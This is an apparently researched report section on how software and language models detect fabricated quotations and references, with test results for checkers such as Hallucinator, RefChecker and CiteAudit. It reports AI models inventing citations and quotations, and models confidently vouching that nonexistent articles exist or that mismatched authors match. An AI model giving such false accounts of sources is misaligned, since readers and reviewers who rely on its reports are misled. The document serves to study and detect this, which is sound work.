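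The result concerns whole answers to debate questions, not short quotations. Live speech tends to ramble, so some of the advantage may have come from tidier prose. But printed quotations are usually tidy too, so tidiness does little to help readers tell real ones from invented ones. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can probably imitate people better.

A famous name may also change what readers think a sentence means. In 1948 the psychologist Solomon Asch examined reactions to Thomas Jefferson's remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Earlier work had found that students agreed with it more when they thought it was Jefferson's than Lenin's. Asch found that they also tended to take "rebellion" to mean mild political agitation under Jefferson's name and revolution under Lenin's.

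This suggests that an anchor can protect a false quotation in a way that has little to do with trust. Readers who believe a remark is Swisher's may interpret it to fit what she would mean, and so overlook signs that she did not say it. However, Asch's students judged the remark itself, not whether Jefferson or Lenin had made it. The experiment with the BBC's logo came closer to that question, and the logo raised belief only slightly.

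### What software can compare

Checking a quotation automatically is easiest when the full source is available. A program can search the source for the quoted words, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and flag the quotation if they are missing, all without a language model. Such a search would have flagged the false quotations in the Ars Technica article, and it would catch the ones that Rosenbaum said ChatGPT gave him from transcripts. In the *Berlingske* case, the program would at least have found no source to search.

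Exact matching is too strict for speech, because reporters routinely leave out hesitations and false starts. Suppose a minister says, "We will not, um, we won't support the bill this year." An honest reporter prints "We won't support the bill this year", and a faulty tool produces "We will support the bill this year". Both versions delete four words from the original, so a checker that only counts deletions must accept both or reject both. To tell them apart, it has to compare meanings, which brings back the risk of error that exact matching avoids.

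GPT-5 caught nearly all the slightly altered legal quotations in the test by Liu and colleagues, but each came with a citation to a particular published decision. The result is little evidence of how well GPT-5 would check remarks from a podcast or a press conference.

Checking a quotation against a recording takes another step, because a program must first turn the sound into text. Cyca notes that journalists use transcription tools such as Otter to find a passage, then transcribe it by hand because they know not to trust every word. A transcription error could make a genuine quotation look false. For Poilievre's speech, listening to the linked video was the safer check. A program that tested only whether the link worked would have passed the false quotation.

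When a quotation has no named source, the software has to search everything it can reach, and a failed search is weaker evidence that the quotation is invented. How much weaker depends on the share of genuine quotations the search normally finds. Suppose that 5% of quotations are invented and that a search never finds those.

| Where the quotations come from | Genuine quotations the search finds | Chance that a quotation it cannot find is invented |
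|---|---|---|
| A complete source that the program holds | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly published writing | 95% | 51% |
| Mostly speech | 40% | 8% |

In the last row, a checker that flagged every quotation it could not find would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The percentages in the first two columns of figures are illustrative, but the pattern explains why a tool that works well on a transcript may be almost useless on a profile full of remarks made in conversation.

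A successful search can mislead too. Someone searching loosely might find McIntyre's phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" and accept the whole sentence. Harbinger's notes recommend opening every link an AI gives and confirming that the exact quoted words are on the page. That is good advice if the page is the original source, such as Shambaugh's blog post, but it fails if the page is someone else's report of what the speaker said. For more than two weeks in the spring of 2026, anyone who searched for Poilievre's remark about turncoats could have found it, word for word, in *The New York Times*.

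## How reference-checking software works and what misleads it

Software can check a scholarly reference more easily than a remark from an interview, because databases list most of the works that researchers cite. A checking program searches these databases for each reference. Most of its mistakes come from how closely it requires a reference to match a listed work, but some occur because the databases also list some invented works.

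### From a PDF to a verdict

Hallucinator is a free program that two computer scientists developed to screen papers submitted to conferences they were chairing. Stringhini and Blackburn explain in *Is This the Real Life?* that the coding assistant Claude Code wrote nearly all of it, but that the program doesn't use AI to make its decisions.

A checker first has to find the reference list in a PDF, a format that records where characters sit on a page but often not which part of the document they belong to. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a simple method of taking the text between the last appearance of "references" or "bibliography" and the next "appendix".

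The software then splits each reference into fields. Hallucinator has rules for 20 reference formats and tries to rejoin words hyphenated across two lines. It still sometimes includes an author's name or the journal's name in the title. Other checkers use a language model for this step, including the one on the AtomGPT website, which is described and tested in *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026). That checker's model can split the same reference slightly differently on different runs, which sometimes changes the verdict.

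Hallucinator then searches nine sources, including Crossref, PubMed and DBLP, a database of computer science papers. No single source is complete. In one sample run, DBLP had 1,941 of the 2,641 references that the program looked up there, and the other sources supplied many of the rest.

A record counts as a match if it has the same title and authors as the reference. Hallucinator also checks where any DOI or arXiv number leads. It ignores the year and venue because these vary too much in genuine references. For example, researchers call one security conference both "Oakland" and "IEEE S&P", and many papers appear on arXiv before a conference publishes them.

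AtomGPT's checker gives each reference a score instead. It rates the similarity of the title, authors and journal to those of a real paper from 0 to 100, then combines the ratings:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A reference is "verified" if it scores at least 80, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If the search returns several papers, the checker uses the one with the highest score.

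Hallucinator leaves the final decision to a person. It lists the references it could not match and gives a link to a Google Scholar search for each, because Google blocks automated searches. The automatic check of 9,777 references from 187 conference papers took 22 minutes.

### Three fabrications and four rules

Three real examples show why it matters which fields a program compares.

Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT for prominent papers on fuzzing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program many unusual inputs. ChatGPT gave the correct title, conference and year for a 2018 paper, "QSYM: A Practical Concolic Execution Engine Tailored for Hybrid Fuzzing", but credited it to the wrong five people.

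The other two appeared in NeurIPS papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists what was wrong with each. One credits Mario Paolone and eight colleagues with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", but the nine published a different paper together in 2020. The other cites an invented paper, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", under the number arXiv:2107.13586, which belongs to a different paper by different people.

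The table shows the results of applying four rules to these references by hand, assuming the program compares each field exactly. The first three rules each accept a reference if the one field they check belongs to a real paper. The last accepts a reference only if every field it can compare matches the same paper.

| Fabrication | Title only | Authors only | Identifier only | All fields together |
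|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSYM with the wrong authors | Accepts | Rejects | No identifier to check | Rejects |
| Paolone's group with an invented title | Rejects | Accepts | No identifier to check | Rejects |
| Invented EFL paper with a real arXiv number | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Each rule that checks only one field accepts the fabrication that has its real detail in that field. A program that accepted a reference when any one field matched would accept all three fabrications.

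A program can check every field and still miss a fabricated reference if it lets the fields match different papers. Shmatko and colleagues list a reference that credits "DeepFM", a real paper on predicting clicks, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference. Those authors, the conference and the year belong to a different real paper. Every field would pass on its own, so the program has to require a single record that contains them all. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports that language models also routinely produce references whose DOI and arXiv number lead to different papers.

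A weighted score can also let a fabrication through, even though it uses several fields. AtomGPT's checker compares authors by surname, and three of the five invented QSYM authors (Yun, Kim and Lee) share a surname with a real one. The author rating is therefore 60. If the title and conference both get 100, the score is

0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 100 = 90

The checker would label this reference "verified" under its published formula. If none of the surnames had matched, the score would have been 75, or "partial".

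The result is even worse if the program fails to read the authors' names. It then uses the title's rating as the author rating, so that genuine references do not lose points for missing details. A reference with a real title and false authors that the program could not read would score 100.

Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on the hundred NeurIPS fabrications and found that the titles often closely resembled real ones. The fabrications it rated "partial" had an average rating of 93.6 for title and 8.1 for authors. The low author ratings kept most of these references from being verified, although authors count for only a quarter of the score.

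### How close two titles must be

Programs usually allow small differences between titles, since a misspelt word does not make a reference false. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. If d is that distance and L is the length of the longer title, then

similarity = 1 − d/L

The QSYM title has 71 characters, including spaces and the colon. Suppose a model changes two words and produces "QSYM: A Practical Symbolic Execution Engine Tailored for Kernel Fuzzing". This title would describe a different study, because a kernel is the core of an operating system. Changing "concolic" to "symbolic" takes four character replacements, and changing "hybrid" to "kernel" takes six. The distance is 10, so the similarity is 1 − 10/71, or about 0.86.

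Xu and colleagues accept titles with a similarity above 0.9, which they say allows roughly one or two words to differ in a long title. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) also uses 0.9 by default, though a sample script in the paper sets the cut-off at 70 out of 100. The next table compares these two thresholds with a much stricter one. Its last three rows show how a genuine reference to QSYM could differ from the full title.

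| Title compared with the real one | Distance | Similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: "symbolic" and "kernel" | 10 | 0.86 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Invented: "kernel" only | 6 | 0.92 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Genuine: "tai- lored", broken across two lines | 2 | 0.97 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Genuine: "in USENIX Security Symposium" run into the title | 29 | 0.71 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
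| Genuine: "QSYM" without its subtitle | 67 | 0.06 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

No threshold classifies all five correctly. The loosest accepts both invented titles, and the strictest rejects a genuine reference because of a hyphen and a space. The usual threshold, 0.9, accepts one invented title and rejects two genuine references.

Cleaning the text first helps with the hyphen. The missing subtitle is harder to handle because some databases record only a paper's main title. A program could compare only the part before the colon, but it would then accept any invented title beginning with "QSYM:".

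Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 because only 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of model-written references. The model-written references that scored above 0.9 included real works, so this does not mean that half of all fabrications pass. At a conference with 5,000 papers of 40 references each, 0.4% would still come to 800 references.

*CiteAudit* (2026) calls replacing a technical term with a related one "keyword substitution" and warns that such changes can look legitimate to both people and software. A language model used to check references can also make this mistake. In a small pilot study by Ali and Elawady, the only invented work that Gemini missed had a title closely resembling a real one.

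A program can add a middle category for references it can't clearly classify as real or fabricated. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) combines several fields into a score and labels references scoring between 0.60 and 0.85 "unresolved". These include real papers with incomplete records and fabrications that partly resemble an unrelated work, so someone still has to sort them.

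### Why author mismatches are noisy

Comparing authors would expose the QSYM fabrication whatever the title threshold, but Sakai and colleagues match references by title alone. They point out that titles usually appear in full, while references often shorten first names to initials, omit middle names or replace most authors with "et al."

Hallucinator does compare authors. When Stringhini and Blackburn ran it on 50 NeurIPS papers, 69 references matched a real title but not its authors. The two researchers then checked every flagged reference by hand and attributed 23 false alarms to differences between author lists, for three reasons:

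- References to a chapter in an edited book often name the book's editor instead of the chapter's authors.
- References to a company's or agency's report may list the organisation in place of the people who wrote it, or the reverse. This happened four times with the GPT-4 report and twice with one from DeepSeek.
- Crossref and some other databases sometimes return a record with no authors. This happened eight times.

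Another 32 false alarms came from errors in reading the PDF or matching the text, and ten from works that none of the program's sources contained.

The software cannot always distinguish a genuine reference from a fabricated one. If a paper cites the GPT-4 report under the name "OpenAI" and the database lists individual researchers, the citation and the database record have no author in common. A fabricated reference that combines a real title with entirely invented authors also shares no author with the database record. A better measure of name similarity would not help, because the similarity is zero in both cases.

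Specific exceptions could help. A program could treat an empty author list as missing information instead of a mismatch, which would remove the eight Crossref-type errors. But it could detect false authors on those works only if another database listed the real ones. Likewise, if it accepted an organisation's name in place of any list of authors, a model could credit someone else's paper to OpenAI and the program wouldn't flag it.

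Allowing some of the authors to differ can also let false references through. RefChecker, the program that Russinovich and colleagues used in their audit, treats a reference with at least three authors as suspicious if fewer than 60% of them match. One of the NeurIPS references cites a real paper, "MuSR", but leaves out two of its authors and adds Kyle Richardson, who did not write it. Three of the four names are correct, so 75% match and the rule would not flag the reference. The invented QSYM authors would also narrowly pass if a program applied the rule to surnames alone, since exactly 60% match.

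Requiring every name to match exactly would catch both, but it would flag many more genuine references. In a sample output, RefChecker reports an error because a reference lists Minh-Thang Luong and the database lists the same person as Thang Luong.

### Passing doubtful cases to a search or a person

RefChecker separates ordinary errors from suspected fabrications by looking more closely at the worst mismatches. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, lists four reasons for sending a reference to a language model that can search the web:

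- None of the databases contains the work.
- The author overlap is below 60%, for references with at least three authors.
- The DOI or arXiv number leads to a different paper.
- The web address is broken or leads to a different paper.

A wrong year or a variation in the venue's name is not enough.

The model has to look for a page devoted to the cited work, and a mention in another paper's reference list does not count. If the model finds one, RefChecker compares the reference's title, authors and year with the details on that page. This can clear a genuine reference that RefChecker first compared with the wrong edition or with a similarly titled paper. If important differences remain, the reference still counts as an error.

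This second comparison limits how much the program relies on the model's judgement. Russinovich and colleagues report that one scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

*How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Data School, 2026) describes a more cautious use of a language model. When no database had a title at least 90% similar to the one cited, the researchers gave the reference to a model with a search engine. The model could clear a reference but not condemn it. This rule protects authors from false accusations by the model, but a fabrication still gets through if the model clears it by mistake.

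A person usually makes the final check. The program in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* displays the closest match it found and highlights the differences. If a web search finds nothing either, someone looks through the journal or proceedings at the pages where the work should be. Reporters at *Nature* worked in a similar order for the feature by Naddaf and Quill, checking the link, then the web, then the journal's archive.

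As with court decisions, looking at the cited pages gives stronger evidence than a failed search. If another article occupies pages 3627 to 3635 of the volume that supposedly contains the Paolone group's paper, the reference is wrong. But this takes time. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to check 2,530 flagged references.

### How an invented work acquires a record

Searches can also find records of works that do not exist. The false reference to Guillaume Cabanac's preprint was a single corrupted citation, which the journal corrected. A clearer example of an invented work with its own record involves Ben Williamson, who studies education and data at the University of Edinburgh.

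Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, recounts that a paper submitted in December 2025 to a journal he edits cited an article of his called "Education governance and datafication", supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had published in that journal and worked on those subjects, but had never written the article. When he searched for the title, he found it credited to himself and Nelli Piattoeva in a different journal in 2022. He and Piattoeva had written together, but they had not written that article either. University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) also describes it as a "phantom article" that came to circulate on its own.

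By late 2025 the version with two authors had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Tay explains how this can happen in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar reads the reference lists of the papers it covers and tries to match each reference to a work it has already found. If there is no match, it may create an entry marked "[CITATION]" from the reference itself. The entry then collects citations like any other, even though Google Scholar has never found the work itself. Tay guesses that several papers must cite a work before it gets an entry.

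These entries have a legitimate purpose, since many real works exist only in print or on websites that Google Scholar does not treat as scholarly. Tay's own blog posts have entries because researchers have cited the posts. But an invented work can also get an entry by being cited. Library systems may then turn the reference into a catalogue page that looks like a record of a real article, with a button to request a copy.

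Language models did not create this problem. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes a made-up article that the publisher Elsevier had used only to show authors how to format references. Nearly 400 articles in Web of Science, a large citation database, cited it as if it were real. Some articles that cite the Williamson phantom are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people may have made the original error. However, Tay says that these articles come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong.

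Language models can add to the problem by writing papers that cite invented works. Stringhini and Blackburn found some fabricated references listed on Google Scholar with no PDF available. The papers citing them were AI-generated, and Google Scholar had indexed those papers because they were on arXiv.

An invented work might also enter a model's training data and come out again as a reference. Ansari proposed this for "Neuralrgb-d", but that false reference probably just stayed in the authors' own files, because the preprint that cited it earlier was almost certainly an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper. The preprint is called "NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment", and Shmatko and colleagues list the NeurIPS paper as "NFL-BA: Near-Field Light Bundle Adjustment for SLAM in Dynamic Lighting".

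Without that example, there is little evidence that models learn particular invented references from training. Tay thinks it unlikely, because each one makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. He proposes testing whether models produce well-known phantom references more often than expected. One with dozens of citations, such as Williamson's, would be a good candidate.

Models can pick up fabricated references when they search. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva article, and it replied confidently that the article existed. Its evidence was a page from another journal that had cited it. A paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the article as fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

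A checker that accepts any search hit would make the same mistake. It would also become more likely to accept an invented work as more people cited it, because every citation adds another page that a search can find. RefChecker guards against this by requiring a page devoted to the work, provided that the model doing the search can tell such a page from a catalogue entry built from someone else's reference.

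Databases that do not create citation-only entries are safer to search. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a work they already hold. However, a loose match could link an invented reference to a similar real paper. A checker that relied on that link would report the real paper as proof that the invented one exists.

Hallucinator cannot search Google Scholar automatically, but it provides a link for a person to follow, and that person can be misled while trying to clear false alarms. Some genuine works appear on Google Scholar only as citations, including some of the old papers among the ten that Hallucinator's sources lacked. The person therefore cannot tell from a citation-only entry whether a work is real, like those papers, or fabricated, like the Williamson phantom. For a journal article, the person could settle the question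 by opening the volume at the cited pages.

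## What tests of reference-checking tools found

A checker's catch rate is the share of bad references it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of good references it flags. Judging a checker requires both, because a program that flagged every reference would have a perfect catch rate but be useless.

### Five programs on the same references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five programs on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 problematic. The programs were Hallucinator, RefChecker, HalluCiteChecker, HalRef (Hallucinated Reference Finder) and CheckIfExist, which compares each reference with records in three databases.

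The rates below come from their counts. The last column is a projection for a collection in which one reference in 100 is bad, as explained in the next part.

| Program | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Flags that would be right if 1 in 100 were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 1.9% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 2.2% |
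| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 1.0% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 1.9% |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 bad references but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 bad references. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the good references than of the bad ones, so its warnings did not help identify bad references in this test. It is designed for bibliography files and for papers in the two-column style of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), so the test documents may not have suited it.

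The 33 "problematic" cases include wrong titles, mismatched authors and venues, faulty DOIs, references that could not be verified and works cited with the wrong publication status. Some could be honest mistakes rather than inventions, and the totals don't show how many were anchored fabrications.

The sample is also small, so catching 32 of 33 bad references is compatible with a true catch rate from about 84% to nearly 100%. One document supplied 26 of the 33, so a quirk in its formatting could have shifted every program's results. Each program was tested with the formats it supported, so they did not all receive the same input.

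The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a flag, because RefChecker reports both errors and milder warnings. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper on another subject, describes running RefChecker on 26 of its own references. The program reported no errors and 19 warnings, all harmless, such as one about a preprint that had since appeared in a journal. The false alarm rate was zero if only errors count as flags, but high if warnings count too. Badalova and Mayr advise checking warnings by hand, so they may have counted them as flags.

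### Why most flags would be wrong

In the test itself, 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags were right, or 47%. That is because nearly a third of the references were bad, which is far more than in most papers. If p is the share of references that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 100 references in a collection of 10,000 are bad. At the rates in this test, RefChecker would flag 97 of them, along with about 5,020 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about 1.9% of its flags would be correct.

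HalluCiteChecker would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more bad references, so the same share of its flags would be right. When bad references are rare, the ratio of the catch rate to the false alarm rate matters most. If one reference in 100 is bad, even a checker that caught every bad one would need a false alarm rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be right.

A rate of one in 100 is probably too high for many collections. Badalova and Mayr report that Zhao and colleagues' estimates for 2025 were 0.39% on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, but 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site used mainly by social scientists. At the arXiv rate, about one RefChecker flag in 135 would be right.

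These projections are only as accurate as the rates they use, and a program's rates can vary widely from one test to another.

### One program in three tests

Hallucinator has been tested at least three times. Stringhini and Blackburn, who developed it, ran it on the 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found a hundred fabrications. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and a manual check confirmed 107. The other 65 were false alarms, mostly caused by errors in reading or matching the text and by differences between author lists. The false alarm rate was about 2.6%, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test.

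Authors had corrected 26 of GPTZero's hundred references by the time of the test, and Hallucinator rightly accepted those. It flagged 71 of the other 74 and misread the titles of the remaining three. It also found 36 bad references that GPTZero had not listed, so GPTZero's list left out about a third of the known bad references still in the papers. Ansari classified only the references on that list, so Ansari's findings about what gets past peer review depend partly on what one commercial detector flagged.

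In the third test, Li, Lin and Ma (*Source or It Didn't Happen*, 2026) changed one field in each of a set of real references. They then ran several checkers on the altered references, both as PDFs and as BibTeX entries, which label every field.

| Test of Hallucinator | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stringhini and Blackburn, NeurIPS papers | 96% of those still on GPTZero's list | 2.6% |
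| Badalova and Mayr, three documents | 88% | 39% |
| Li and colleagues, BibTeX entries | 24% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues, PDFs | 27% | 17% |

The catch rates were low partly because Hallucinator does not check venues, years or minor details such as page numbers, and nearly half of the altered references had errors of that kind. But even if all 283 BibTeX entries it caught had wrong titles, authors or identifiers, it would have caught fewer than half of the 598 references with such errors.

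The difference in false alarms is harder to explain. Stringhini and Blackburn tuned the program on computer science papers, and the NeurIPS papers belong to that field. PDFs also add errors, as the last two rows show. If one reference in 100 were bad, about 27% of Hallucinator's flags would be right at the rates from the NeurIPS papers, but only about 2% at the rates from the three documents.

### General language models as checkers

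*CiteAudit* tested several capable language models on two sets of references. The first combined 3,586 verified references with 2,500 that the researchers had altered: 1,000 with wrong titles, 1,000 with wrong authors and 500 with other wrong details. The second came from real manuscripts and had 2,889 good references and 467 bad ones.

| Checker | Altered set: caught | Altered set: false alarms | Real set: caught | Real set: false alarms |
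|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own program | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the good references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 good references in the second. References in real manuscripts are messier, with missing fields and several versions of the same paper, so a test on clean entries can badly understate false alarms. The researchers also observed that chatbots did not reliably search, even when told to.

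The paper argues that its altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the good references, on which GPTZero's false alarm rate nearly tripled.

How well the program works also depends on the language model it uses. In *CiteAnchor*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) reran it on the real set with two other models. It caught 77% of the bad references with GPT-5.6 Luna and 48% with a much smaller open model. They kept the original instructions, which may not have suited the new models.

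*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models on judging references without looking anything up. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references but also flagged 70% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 5% of the good ones but missed half of the bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, catching just over 90% of the bad references and flagging about 15% of the good ones.

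When GPT-5.1 could run up to five database searches per reference, its catch rate rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. No database is complete, so many real papers get flagged this way.

Three other results make a model's false alarm rate hard to rely on:

- GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of good references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training. It seems to have treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated.
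- Rewording the instructions changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had a false alarm rate of 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September on the same references, so the hosted service had apparently changed.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by combining the two methods. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they caught 99% of the bad references, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. If one reference in 100 were bad, only about 21% of flags would be correct at these rates.

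None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well make better checkers.

### An audit whose flags were all wrong

The first version of a preprint by İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdraws that finding. None of the 939 references that the first audit classed as phantoms was a fabrication.

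The software had caused most of the problems. Its rule for reading DOIs also captured whatever text came after them, so valid DOIs failed. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and never treated a failed search as proof that a work did not exist. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing. The first audit had therefore raised hundreds of false alarms and missed every real fabrication.

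Nine of the 13 were anchored fabrications that combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine also had the real work's arXiv number. An automated comparison of author lists flagged only two of the nine. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the few fabrications in an ordinary set of papers may be the kind that is hardest for software to detect.

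### Whether real parts lower the catch rate

If the anchor explanation is right, checkers should miss fabrications that contain real parts more often than those that don't. Most tests so far, including those of RefChecker, CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, HalRef and Hallucinator, cannot show whether they do because they report one catch rate for all kinds of error. *CiteAudit* sorted its altered references by type but reported only totals.

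Four studies do separate the types. In the test by Li and colleagues, every altered reference had one wrong field, and its other fields came from a real paper. The table shows how often each checker correctly identified the kind of error. GPTZero worked from PDFs and the others from BibTeX entries. CiteTracer is the researchers' own program.

| The wrong field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPTZero | CiteTracer |
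|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 91% | 75% | 20% | 51% | 100% |
| Authors | 89% | 55% | 26% | 35% | 99% |
| Venue | 92% | 95% | 53% | Not tested | 99% |
| Year | 98% | 95% | 70% | 73% | 95% |
| Identifier | 98% | 99% | 47% | 33% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had the most difficulty detecting wrong authors. CiteTracer's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because its developers designed it around the same categories of error that the test used. They also ran it on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected, and it flagged 97% of them. That set had no valid references, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The flagged references had an average of 2.24 kinds of error, which gives a checker more than one chance to notice a problem.

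This test has no total fabrications to compare with the anchored ones. The test by Kim and colleagues allows a closer comparison because its 14 types of error include placeholder names and nonexistent venues. Most models caught nearly all of those. Almost every model had the most trouble with real titles paired with another paper's authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

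References with an invented title under real authors' names were easier to catch, at least for GPT-5.1, which caught 74% or more of them. A real title therefore seems to hide a fabrication better than a real author's name does. This fits how most checkers work, since they search for the title first. But the models in this comparison judged from memory, so the result is weaker evidence about programs that search databases.

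Tong and colleagues provide evidence about a program that does search. They took 423 of the bad references that *CiteAudit* had collected from real manuscripts and tried to trace each to a real work. They succeeded with 252, of which 185 had only the authors wrong. Fabrications that pair a real title with false authors, like the "Programming Is Hard" reference, may therefore be very common, although some of the 185 could be careless errors.

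Their own program, CiteAnchor, caught at least 92% of the untraceable references when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Based on the published figures, it caught between 66% and 87% of the traceable ones. The lower figure counts only references for which it also proposed a source, and the upper one is calculated from the total number it missed. With a smaller open model, the possible ranges for the two kinds of reference overlap, so the difference is less certain.

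This is the best evidence that a real part can help a fabricated reference get past checking software, but the comparison is imperfect. An untraceable reference may still name a real author or journal. Some traceable references may have only small errors, which a checker has to tolerate to avoid flagging good references.

A real title can mislead a checker. For example, one reference cited "ATOM3D", a real paper about molecules, but seven of the ten authors it listed were not among the paper's 13. Three other checkers accepted the reference. CiteAudit's program attributed the mismatch to shortened or inconsistent records, while GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly stated that the authors matched, both with and without web search.

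*CiteCheck* (2026) also separates the two kinds. It used a model to make small changes to some real references and to replace others with entirely invented works. The invented titles had to include at least one made-up name, such as a method or dataset that does not exist, which could make them easier to spot than the fabrications in real papers.

### Whether citations sway a model's judgement

A language model used as a checker might also give too much weight to a source that looks authoritative. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested a related question with AuthorityBench, a collection of 220,564 prompts. Each prompt attached a real or invented citation to a true or false claim, and the researchers measured how often seven models gave a wrong answer.

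All seven models made more errors on true claims when an invented citation came with them, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Simple deference to citations would not explain this, because it should make models accept more false claims without harming their accuracy on true ones. On false claims, invented citations led to more errors in three models but fewer in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the latter three, a citation seems to have made the model more likely to reject a claim, whether or not it was true.

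The journal's prestige made almost no difference to error rates, which varied by less than four percentage points across the four levels of prestige, with no consistent trend. An invented citation to *Nature* had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal. This is evidence against the idea that models are less likely to catch a fabrication when it cites a famous journal. But the experiment did not compare famous authors with unknown ones, and its questions were about the claims, not about whether the sources existed.

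Models defer to some signs of authority. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models a note that endorsed a wrong answer and was attributed to a verified source. Seven of the models then got wrong between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note. The models followed the note more often when it sounded more authoritative.

This could matter for a checker that searches the web, because a search may return a page that repeats the fabrication. Tong and colleagues describe an invented survey on deploying language models, cited with an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. CiteAudit's program accepted the reference and cited a web page that reproduced its title and authors as evidence.

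### The support check

All of these programs test only whether a reference describes a real work, not whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Stringhini and Blackburn call unsupported claims the more insidious problem and plan to work on them next.

The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) lists a 2024 test by Zhang and Abernethy of support checks, which assess whether a cited paper supports the statement citing it. The test used 250 real pairs of a statement and its cited reference. The evidence could be the cited paper's title, abstract, retrieved passages or full PDF. The type of evidence matters because many papers are behind paywalls, and an abstract may confirm a main finding but rarely a detail of the method. With only 250 pairs, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

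The clearest published accuracy figure comes from law. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 83.2% of unsupported legal claims. Results may differ for scientific papers, and there seems to be no comparable figure for any of the academic checkers above.

### Penalties and human review

False alarms matter more now that many computer science conferences desk-reject papers with fabricated references, meaning that the organisers turn the papers down without a full review.

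| Venue | What happened |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Desk-rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | Desk-rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions |
| ACSAC 2025, a security conference | Desk-rejected 8 of 408 submissions |
| ICWSM 2026, a social media conference, January cycle | Found fabricated references in 11 of 298 submissions |
| ACL 2026 | Found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks |

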